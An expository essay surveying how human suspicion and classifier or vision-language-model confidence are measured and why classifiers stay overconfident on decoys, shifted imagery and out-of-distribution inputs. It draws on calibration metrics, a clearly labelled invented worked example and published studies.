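# Human suspicion and classifier overconfidence when inputs are deceptive

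## How doubt is defined and measured in people and in classifiers

Military deception means making an enemy believe something false, with tools such as dummy vehicles, camouflage and faked messages. For most of its history, the observers it targeted were people, such as sentries, pilots and photo analysts. Image classifiers now do some of that observing. A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort images into a fixed list of categories, such as launcher, truck or building. Each answer comes with an estimated probability that it is right.

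People and classifiers seem to fail differently when the target is fake. A person may sense that something is off and hold back, while a classifier may report near-certainty about a plywood launcher. In one known case, a US Air Force test, a target-recognition system's stated confidence was far higher than its accuracy. It is hard to establish whether this difference between people and classifiers holds in general, partly because "doubt" can mean a low probability, a feeling about an enemy's intentions, or a decision not to fire. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have each built measures for some aspects of doubt, but these measures only partly correspond.

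### Inputs that mislead, with and without an opponent

A deceptive input is anything an opponent makes or arranges so that the observer will misread it, such as a decoy, a camouflaged vehicle or a faked message. An adversarial input is a deceptive input designed specifically to mislead a machine-learning model. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data on which the model trained, whether or not anyone meant it to mislead.

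Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish two ways data can differ from the training set. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the categories stay the same, as with snow on a familiar truck. In semantic shift, new categories appear. Their example of an input outside the categories is a selfie uploaded to a food classifier. Models of this kind can assign unknown inputs to a known category with high confidence.

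For adversarial inputs Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the standard formal definition:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne f(x)$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary image, $\delta$ is a change whose size stays under a small limit $\varepsilon$, and $f$ is the classifier. The altered image looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it differently. Statistically, this is a covariate shift, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists adversarial perturbations alongside changes of background and sensor. Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish adversarial perturbations from the others by their malicious intent. The formula doesn't include intent, so a program that only measures distance from the training data has no direct way to tell an attack from a dusty lens.

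Some of the worst misreadings happen when nobody is trying to deceive the system. Karunanayake and colleagues cite the May 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in which the car's vision system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and the driver died.

Decoys fit these categories awkwardly. An inflatable launcher is a different object with a launcher's outline, rather than a picture of a launcher with a small change. If the classifier has no "decoy" category, the balloon is an out-of-distribution input that an opponent has deliberately supplied. If the training set included balloons of that make, the balloon is an ordinary input for the classifier but still a deceptive one. An enemy could also paint a pattern on the balloon to defeat a known classifier, which would make it both adversarial and out-of-distribution. The presence of an opponent matters in practice as well as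 for definitions, because an opponent, unlike fog, can learn which tricks worked and adapt.

### Ordinary doubt, distrust and suspicion

An operator who can't tell whether a blurred image shows a launcher is in ordinary doubt, which haze alone can cause. A suspicious operator also thinks that somebody may have arranged the picture.

Most human-factors work on this subject relies on the definition of suspicion in *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014), which reviewed research in communication, psychology, management, marketing and other fields. The paper describes suspicion as three components occurring at once: uncertainty, perceived malicious intent, and extra mental work, such as thinking up other explanations for whatever seems wrong. For information technology, it defines suspicion as "a person's simultaneous state of cognitive activity, uncertainty,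 and perceived malintent" about information that an outside agent generates, collates, sends, analyses or implements electronically. Imagery on an operator's screen fits this definition fairly easily.

Trust and distrust are attitudes towards a source. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) adopts Lee and See's widely used definition of trust in automation, the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Distrust is the expectation that the agent will fail or mislead. Bobko and colleagues conclude that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can set it off, so distrust and suspicion are different. Someone who distrusts a source may have stopped thinking about it, while someone who is suspicious is still undecided.

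*Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017), a report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes suspicious users as people who suspend judgment and keep collecting evidence until they know enough to trust or distrust. Its questionnaire uses eleven everyday scenes to measure how prone a person is to suspicion. In one scene, a stranger at a petrol station asks for money because his car has broken down on the way to a funeral. Respondents rate how well four reactions describe them. Believing him counts as trust. Wondering whether he is lying counts as uncertainty with perceived malintent, and questioning him counts as uncertainty with mental activity. Being certain that he is a con man, and calling the police or walking off, counts as paranoia. Under this scheme, a crew that is certain every launcher in the valley is a dummy is not suspicious, and it will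 pass over the real ones too.

The same programme produced a scale for suspicion at a given moment, with twenty statements such as "I kept thinking that some behaviors were unusual" and five levels of agreement. The developers tried the first version on 52 bank employees and later gave a revised one to students. The scale gives a level of agreement rather than a probability, so nobody can check it against the facts as they would a weather forecast.

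Human suspicion is hard to compare with a classifier's confidence because a low number from an image classifier corresponds at best to the uncertainty component of suspicion. An ordinary classifier runs its calculation once, without estimating anyone's intentions or looking for another explanation. Behaviour is easier to compare. A person can decline to classify or act until more is known, and engineers can program a classifier to do the same, which they call abstention or rejection. Answering only when confidence passes a threshold is called selective prediction. When holding back is the right choice depends on how harmful a false alarm or a missed decoy would be.

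### Confidence and calibration

An invented example makes the measures easier to follow, and all figures computed from it below are also invented. An operator and a classifier each judge the same 100 images, 80 of real launchers and 20 of decoys. For each image, both must answer "launcher" or "decoy" and give their confidence, meaning the probability that the answer is right. The classifier answers "launcher" every time with 95% confidence, so it is right on all 80 real launchers and wrong on all 20 decoys. The operator is 90% confident on each real launcher and gets 76 right, and is 60% confident on each decoy and gets 8 right.

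A person's confidence is whatever the person states. A classifier's confidence comes out of a formula. The network first produces a raw score $z_k$ for each category $k$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\text{confidence} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The category with the largest value becomes the answer and the value itself becomes the confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call such a number calibrated when it behaves as a true probability. If $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted category, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

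$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

so that of 100 answers at 0.8, 80 are right. Overconfidence is confidence above accuracy. The definition applies to people without any change, which is what makes it useful here.

No finite test can check every value of $p$, so analysts sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of those gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

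$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The classifier's answers all fall in one bin, with 95% confidence and 80% accuracy, so its ECE is 0.15. The operator's answers fall in two bins. The operator is right on 95% of the 80 images rated at 90% confidence, a gap of 0.05, and on 40% of the 20 images rated at 60%, a gap of 0.20. The operator's ECE is the weighted sum of these gaps, 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08.

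The crudest check compares the operator's mean confidence with their accuracy over all 100 images. It detects no miscalibration, since both are 84%. They match because a small underconfidence on many launchers cancels a large overconfidence on a few decoys.

The result also depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Putting all of the operator's answers into one wide bin from 50% to 100% lowers the ECE from 0.08 to zero. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out this weakness and also notes that averaging within a bin can hide a very wrong prediction. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a signed version of the measure, which can distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues describe the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin. The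 operator scores 0.20 on that measure and the classifier 0.15, so the classifier ranks as better calibrated even though it missed all 20 decoys.

### Resolution and the Brier score

Calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy on average, while resolution is how much confidence differs between right and wrong answers. Resolution is arguably more useful to anyone deciding which answers to act on.

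The Brier score depends on both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $f$ and the outcome $c$ (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), and lower is better. The operator has 76 right answers at 90%, 4 wrong at 90%, 8 right at 60% and 12 wrong at 60%, which gives (76 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 + 8 × 0.16 + 12 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.096. The classifier has 80 right and 20 wrong, all at 95%, which gives (80 × 0.0025 + 20 × 0.9025) / 100 = 0.1825.

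Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, set out how the score splits into parts:

$$\text{Brier} = O + C - R$$

$$O = \bar{c}(1-\bar{c}), \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j (f_j - \bar{c}_j)^2, \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j (\bar{c}_j - \bar{c})^2$$

$O$ reflects how hard the task was for this judge. It depends on overall accuracy, $\bar{c}$, and peaks when half the answers are wrong. $C$ is the calibration term, the squared gap between confidence $f_j$ and accuracy $\bar{c}_j$ at each confidence level $j$. $R$ is resolution, the spread of accuracy across those levels, and a higher value improves the judge's score. $O + C - R$ is 0.1344 + 0.0100 − 0.0484 for the operator and 0.1600 + 0.0225 − 0 for the classifier.

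That last zero is the most important figure because the classifier gives every answer the same 95% confidence, which doesn't indicate which answers are likely to be wrong. If a commander refers every answer below 80% confidence to a second analyst, the operator's output splits into 80 answers to act on, of which 76 are right, and 20 to check again. With the classifier, any threshold up to 95% lets all 100 answers through, and any higher threshold stops them all.

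More than half of the difference between the two Brier scores comes from resolution, and less than a third of what remains comes from calibration. A Brier score is therefore a poor stand-in for calibration. *h-calibration* (2025) makes the same objection in general terms, because the ability to discriminate between cases also affects the score.

Fleming and Lau use a made-up quiz player to show that someone can be badly calibrated and still be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. She is right 60% of the time, and she gives 90% confidence to each right answer and 80% to each wrong one. She is badly calibrated because she is far too confident, but anyone who noticed the pattern could keep only her correct answers by discarding those she rated at 80%. A table of corrections to her ratings would fix her calibration, but such a table could not help the classifier in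 the example.

Here, resolution means how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and $R$ is one measure of it. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity and distinguish it from metacognitive bias, the general tendency to give high or low ratings. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* uses "resolution" more narrowly, for the correlation between a person's confidence and accuracy across a task. Fleming and Lau caution that such correlations shift with bias, so someone who tends to give low ratings can seem to lack insight.

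Comparing doubt in people and machines is complicated because confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more easily when the task is easy. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* compared 17 measures and found all of them valid, but every traditional measure depends strongly on task performance. Measures that divide by the performance level depend on it much less. If a classifier finds a set of images easy and a person finds it hard, a raw comparison of their doubt partly reflects how well each recognizes the images.

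### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory deals with a related problem, how an observer tells two kinds of input apart. Imagine that each image produces some amount of evidence of fakery in the observer. Decoys produce more on average, but the amounts vary, so the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the curves in units of their standard deviation. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the observer raises the alarm. Analysts work out both from the hit rate $H$, the share of decoys that the observer calls decoys, and the false-alarm rate $F$, the share of real launchers that the observer calls decoys:

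$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. (This $c$ is the usual symbol for the criterion and has nothing to do with the $c$ of the Brier score.)

In the example, the operator called 8 of 20 decoys and 4 of 80 launchers "decoy", so $H$ is 0.40 and $F$ is 0.05. That gives a d′ of about 1.39 and a criterion of about 0.95. A neutral criterion would be zero, so this operator needs a lot of evidence before calling something a decoy. Suppose a warning moved the criterion to zero but left d′, the ability to tell decoys from launchers, unchanged. The operator would catch about 15 of the 20 decoys but would also reject 19 or 20 real launchers, and overall accuracy would fall from 84% to about 76%. Experiments have to settle whether warnings and training can improve d′ or only move the criterion.

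The classifier never raised the alarm, so its hit and false-alarm rates are both zero and d′ is undefined. An observer who never raises the alarm could still be sensitive but have an extreme criterion. The classifier's outputs cannot reveal any such sensitivity, because it gave launchers and decoys the same 95% confidence.

The same reasoning applies to detecting one's own mistakes. A hit here is high confidence in a right answer, and a false alarm is high confidence in a wrong one. The operator was highly confident in 76 of 84 right answers and in 4 of 16 wrong ones. Fleming and Lau advise against computing an ordinary d′ from such rates, because confidence in right and wrong answers does not follow bell curves of equal width. They prefer either the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate, where 0.5 is chance, or a corrected measure called meta-d′. Dividing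 meta-d′ by d′ gives a measure of how much of the available evidence the confidence rating reflects. The operator's area is about 0.83, and the classifier's is 0.5.

### What the averages hide

| Measure (invented data) | Operator | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 84% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 80% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.096 | 0.1825 |
| Resolution term of the Brier score | 0.048 | 0 |
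| Mean confidence on decoys | 60% | 95% |
| Accuracy on decoys | 40% | 0% |

An enemy cares about the bottom rows. On decoys the operator is 20 points overconfident, even though operator confidence and accuracy match exactly over the whole set, and the classifier is 95 points overconfident. Good overall calibration can hide failure on deceptive inputs. In an extreme case, the classifier could report 80% confidence on every image where it used to report 95%. Because its accuracy is 80%, its calibration error would then be zero and it would be formally perfectly calibrated on this set, but it would still call every decoy a launcher.

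A real operator would not rate all 20 decoys at 60% and all 80 launchers at 90%, as in this example. The ratings for the two groups would overlap, so the operator's resolution would be lower.

Scoring decoys separately is the obvious remedy, but the results can mislead. Polyanskaya (2023), in *I know that I know*, analysed data from 48 people who had learned recurring triplets of syllables, sounds or images, then judged whether test sequences were genuine and how sure they were. Confident answers were more often right on genuine sequences but less often right on most kinds of false sequence. When she sorted the trials by answer instead, this reversal disappeared for spoken syllables, and people were more confident when right than when wrong, whether they had answered "yes" or "no". Throughout, people were also surer when answering "yes" than "no", and accepting a fake means answering "yes".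 Judging syllables is very different from identifying launchers, but anyone who scores an operator on decoys alone faces the same problem of separating a failure to recognise fakes from a habit of being surer when saying "yes".

Calibration also depends on the proportion of decoys, which the enemy can change. Guo and colleagues assume, in describing methods for repairing calibration, that the data used for the repair come from the same distribution as the data in use. An opponent has a strong incentive to break that assumption. If the enemy sends 50 decoys in every hundred objects instead of the 20 in the test, and the operator and the classifier judge exactly as before, the operator's overall overconfidence rises from zero to 7.5 points and the classifier's calibration error rises from 0.15 to 0.45.

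## Why classifiers report high confidence on inputs they misread

The invented classifier in the worked example gave every decoy 95% confidence. Real classifiers often behave similarly, partly because of how they compute confidence. If that is right, overconfidence on strange inputs results from the design, and training on more images of the usual kind won't remove it. The argument is strong for inputs far from the training data, but weaker for decoys, which are meant to look like the real thing, and for some recent vision models.

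### Softmax has no place for "none of these"

Softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the categories the designers listed, so an object outside the list has no share of its own. Suppose a network with three categories gives an image a score of 4 for launcher, 1 for truck and 0 for building. Softmax turns these into 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. If every score were 10 points lower (−6, −9 and −10), the probabilities would be exactly the same, because the common factor cancels:

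$$\frac{e^{z_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_k}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between category scores, so if low scores in every category were a sign that the object resembled none of them, the confidence would not reflect this. In effect, the confidence is the probability that the object is a launcher, assuming it is a launcher, a truck or a building, and a plywood dummy is none of these.

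A network could still express ignorance by giving each category 33%, but that output would also fit a blurred vehicle that could be any of the three. And ordinary training doesn't teach the network to produce it for unfamiliar objects. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct category. The loss is 0.105 at 90%, 0.010 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%, so widening the gaps between scores keeps lowering the loss even on images the network already gets right. Images that belong to no category aren't in the training set and contribute nothing to the loss.

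*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026), a study of classifiers that identify ships in radar images, also notes that softmax confidence tends to be too high and comes from a boundary between categories that training never fitted to out-of-distribution inputs.

### One category pulls ahead far from the data

None of this proves that confidence on a strange input will be high. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large family of networks, it will be high on inputs far enough from the training data.

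The family consists of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The other operations are weighted sums or simple steps such as taking the largest of several values. For any fixed pattern of units switched on and off, each category's score is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. A large enough change to the image can switch some units on or off, and a different linear function then applies. The network thus divides the possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear function.

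Now take an image $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't re-enter it. There are finitely many of them, so the line must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score for category $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k$$

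where $s_k$ is the rate at which that score rises along the line and $a_k$ is a constant. Unless two categories tie for the fastest rate, one of them, $k^*$, pulls away from all the others by a margin that grows with $\alpha$. Softmax then gives it a confidence of

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k^*} e^{-\alpha (s_{k^*} - s_l) + (a_l - a_{k^*})}}$$

Each exponent falls without limit as $\alpha$ grows, so the sum shrinks toward zero and the confidence approaches 1. For two categories whose scores have no constant terms and rise by 1.0 and 0.5 per unit of $\alpha$, the confidence is 73% at $\alpha = 2$, 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 20$.

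The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two categories have identical weights within a region, and Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network is very unlikely to break that condition. Dividing all the scores by a constant before softmax, the usual fix for calibration, only slows the rise of confidence toward 1. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because confidence is high far from the training data. They also proved that a radial basis function network, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, approaches an even split over the categories even though it uses softmax too. The overconfidence therefore comes from combining softmax with scores that keep growing.

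Hein and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and so can't grow to infinity. To see what happens in practice, they multiplied random noise by a growing factor until each network reported 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as aeroplanes and cats. Most of the results were no longer valid images, but when they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, all four ordinarily trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the noise images.

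A more natural test in the same paper showed a milder problem. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% confidence on the kind of photograph it was trained on, where it was right about 91% of the time. On photographs of house numbers, where every possible answer was wrong, it averaged 80%. Confidence therefore helped somewhat to separate the two kinds of image, but a threshold low enough to keep 95% of the genuine photographs also let through 78% of the house numbers. For the digit network, the equivalent threshold let through only 12% of a set of clothing pictures.

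The theorem has two limits when applied to military deception. As stated, it does not cover many newer designs, including the transformers now common in vision, because they contain operations that are not piecewise linear. A good decoy is also close to the training data, since its makers copied the features of a real launcher. A classifier's high confidence in a convincing inflatable has less to do with ReLUs than with the lack of any category for inflatables.

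### Fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that networks can be highly confident about images that people can't recognise. The researchers used an evolutionary program that changed images at random, ran them through a trained network, and kept the image that scored highest for each category. They tested LeNet, which reads digits, and AlexNet, then a well-known network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories.

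Within 50 generations, every run of the program produced images that looked like television static but that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool. When the program altered pixels one at a time, median confidence reached only about 22% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 categories reached 99% or more. When it evolved regular patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations, and many images passed 99.99%. Some of these images also fooled other networks that the program had never used.

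The patterns partly explain the network's high confidence. An image that scored as a baseball had red stitching on a white background and little else of a baseball. Training had taught the network to look for features that distinguish baseballs from the other 999 categories, so a few of those features were enough. Removing some of the repeated elements from a pattern often lowered the confidence slightly, which suggests that the network was adding up local features largely regardless of whether they formed a whole object. To fool such a classifier, a dummy launcher may need only the features that distinguish a launcher from a truck.

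These results are more than a decade old, and AlexNet misclassified 42.6% of ordinary test photographs. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that larger datasets with more categories might make networks harder to fool. Their search also used the network's own scores to find the worst cases, so the results don't show how often a classifier would encounter such an image by accident. They tried retraining the digit reader with an added "fooling images" category, but new fooling images defeated each retrained version.

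### The Air Force test

The best-known military example did not involve deception. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then an assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed the story in its December news digest.

Simpson described an experimental target-recognition program that had worked well under perfect conditions. Its developers first gave it data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. They then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from nearly overhead. The program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but Simpson was more worried that it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the people who had chosen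 the training data. The change of sensor and angle was a covariate shift and involved no adversary, though the article called the episode a reminder of how vulnerable such systems are to an adversary who feeds them false data.

If 90% was the program's average confidence, it was overconfident by 65 points, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was at least 0.65 for any choice of bins. But Simpson could also have meant that the program was highly confident in nine answers out of ten. Simpson didn't say how many images the program was tested on, what the categories were or how confidence was measured. This is an official's spoken account rather than a published study, and it can't show how common such failures are.

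Published work makes at least the fall in accuracy plausible. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images taken at different depression angles (how steeply the radar points down). Networks trained at one angle scored 83% to 89% at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Every training set had 230 images per vehicle type, so differences in the amount of training data can't explain the decline.

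Shaya also found that much of the ordinary score didn't depend on the vehicle. With the vehicle blanked out, the network still identified the right type 63% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing, because the background clutter indicated the type. In unfamiliar scenes, accuracy fell to 23%, but it rose to 31% when the image showed only the vehicle, so the background was causing errors there.

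Categories also compete with each other. At a 45-degree gap, networks recognised 22% of images when their training included no vehicle type from the test angle. When training included most types from that angle, accuracy on the few left out fell to 9%, and the networks classified most of those images as types they had been trained on from that angle. Shaya measured accuracy, not confidence. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) offers a reason why confidence might stay high in such cases: networks use fine visual detail as a shortcut to very sharp probabilities, and changes in viewing conditions mostly alter that detail.

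### Overhead images under cloud, noise and blur

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) made direct measurements for overhead imagery in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested 16 encoders, pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers as input for a small classifier. Some were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, others on ordinary photographs. The team trained a classifier on top of each encoder, using four sets of remote-sensing images, and then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

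On clean images the classifiers averaged 84% accuracy and were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.04. Cloud cut accuracy to 34% at the third severity level and 15% at the fifth, where it covered the whole scene. Low accuracy is expected under total cloud, but a calibrated classifier would have reported very low confidence. The ECE at that level ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and almost all of the error was overconfidence, so a rule that withheld low-confidence answers would have let nearly all of them through. Sensor noise did more damage than cloud. Motion blur did much less, and accuracy was still 47% under the worst blur.

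Training on satellite images made the overconfidence worse. In the two datasets where every encoder received the same colour channels, satellite-trained and photograph-trained encoders had almost identical calibration errors on clean images, but at the third level of cloud the errors were 0.44 and 0.25 respectively. Lehmann and colleagues hypothesise that the cause is rigidity, though their evidence is correlational. The satellite-trained encoders' outputs changed less when the image deteriorated, and the confidence computed from them barely moved even though the useful information had gone. Badly displaced images that got a wrong answer at over 90% confidence made up about 14% of the total for satellite-trained encoders and 6% for the others.

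Calibration on clean images also barely predicted calibration under cloud, which is a concern for anyone choosing a system. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07 at the third level. Buyers may not even have calibration figures for clean images, because Lehmann and colleagues audited 152 papers on such models and found none that reported a calibration measure. The corruptions in these tests were synthetic, and no opponent was choosing what to show.

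### Where newer vision models have improved

Classifiers have a much better record on ordinary photographs. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three established ones (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) and found that the recent models were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. ConvNeXt was more accurate but worse calibrated, though a cautious commander would prefer its underconfidence to overconfidence.

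The team then tested the models on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet and on two sets of new photographs, one made up of images chosen because an older network had misread them. As corruption grew more severe, calibration error rose for the older models and fell for the recent ones. Shifted images raise confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, but the increase is smaller in the recent models, and it improves their calibration because they start out underconfident. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shift. These results suggest that a softmax layer does not inevitably produce extreme overconfidence.

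The improvement didn't carry over to a different subject, though. Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to medical images, including about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions. When they corrupted the lesion photographs, the old pattern returned in every design, including recent ones, with calibration worsening as mistakes increased. They concluded that the robustness came mostly from pretraining on vast numbers of similar images.

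That is a problem for target recognition, where such images are scarce. Defense One reported that developers can collect many pictures of pedestrians but few of Chinese or Russian missiles. Lehmann and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since they also transferred pretrained networks to smaller, specialised datasets.

### Vision-language models

Many newer systems answer questions about an image in words instead of picking from a fixed list. Such a vision-language model could in principle reply "this looks like a decoy" without anyone having defined a decoy category. Its confidence score can come from the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, or from a number it gives when a user asks how sure it is.

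Neither source is reliably better than an ordinary classifier's confidence. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a modest-sized open model, on 2,000 questions about pictures. The model was right 55.6% of the time, but the confidence computed from its word probabilities was above 90% for every answer and averaged 99.9%. The ECE was 0.443, and the confidence had no resolution, much like the invented classifier that rated every image at 95%. The paper cautions that some of this may come from the way it combined probabilities over very short answers. On another set of images the pattern reversed, and no single confidence threshold worked for both sets.

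*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined the 20% of each model's answers that depended least on the image, and counted those that were wrong but had confidence above that model's median. On HallusionBench, a hard benchmark that includes reading figures, 25% to 30% of the examined answers met both conditions for most models. On POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture, the share was 5% to 15%.

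LLaVA-NeXT answered 42% of all HallusionBench questions correctly. If it was equally accurate on this fifth of them, about 29% of its answers would have been wrong but above its median confidence even if its confidence carried no information. Because this share is relative to each model's own median, it reflects resolution (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) more than overconfidence. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B had the smallest share of such errors.

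*VL-Calibration* (2026) sorted 1,000 hand-picked confident errors from its own experiments by cause. The most common cause was a model reporting visual details that were absent or that it had misperceived. In other cases, expectations learned in training overrode what the image showed. An opponent who arranges a scene to match those expectations would exploit the same weakness. The analysis counted any confidence above 40% as high, which is a low threshold.

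A model's stated confidence can also be unreliable. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models stayed overconfident as images deteriorated and their calibration error grew. In its own experiments, on two open models and degraded images, internal probabilities were more informative than stated confidence. This seems to conflict with the saturated probabilities of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probably because the models, questions and ways of combining probabilities differed. Researchers often can't obtain word probabilities from commercial models, so most evidence on internal confidence comes from smaller open ones.

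### Training by reward

Developers build vision-language models on top of language models, which they first train to predict text and then adjust in a stage called post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that post-training causes much of the models' poor calibration. Models trained only to predict text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and training on human ratings make their calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. Most benchmarks also give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so optimizing for these benchmarks trains models to guess rather than admit uncertainty.

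Human ratings add another bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that the programs that stand in for human raters during training often prefer confident answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses no raters. The model attempts a problem with a checkable answer and receives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common algorithm. During training, the model's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy also improved, but by less than confidence, and calibration error, counted only where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

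Ma and colleagues start from the expected reward for a question, which is the total probability that the model gives to correct solutions. This reward is highest when incorrect solutions get no probability, so they argue that the probability collapses onto a single solution. But spreading it over several correct solutions would earn just as much, so the argument shows that the reward doesn't discourage a collapse, not that one must happen. Either way, the model becomes nearly 100% confident on its training questions. Its outputs vary smoothly with the input, so it is also nearly 100% confident on a slightly different question, even if the right answer has changed. They also show that for an overconfident model, under mild assumptions, the adjustment that raises accuracy fastest works against the one that improves calibration.

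Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found a smaller effect. They trained Qwen3 models to make choices such as whether a message is safe, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, which uses labelled examples and the same cross-entropy loss as an ordinary classifier. The results below are for the 8B model. The first test used messages from the same collection as the training data, and the second used a different collection.

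| Training | Accuracy, familiar messages | ECE, familiar messages | Accuracy, unfamiliar messages | ECE, unfamiliar messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 0.173 | 83.6% | 0.155 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 88.1% | 0.039 | 86.8% | 0.068 |
| GRPO | 88.8% | 0.107 | 86.2% | 0.135 |

GRPO lowered the calibration error here, but only by about as much as it raised accuracy. Yaldiz and colleagues plotted the confidence values for the smallest model, and most stayed close to 100%. They suggest that the model settles on an answer while writing out its reasoning and the final word only copies it, so that word's probability is near 1 however strong or weak the reasoning is. Supervised fine-tuning did much better on both collections. Its cross-entropy loss penalises a confident error heavily, whereas GRPO gives a wrong answer a reward of 0 whether the model's confidence is 51% or 99%.

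The untrained models were already overconfident. This seems to contradict the claim that models start out well calibrated, but these models appear to be Qwen3's public releases, which had been through post-training.

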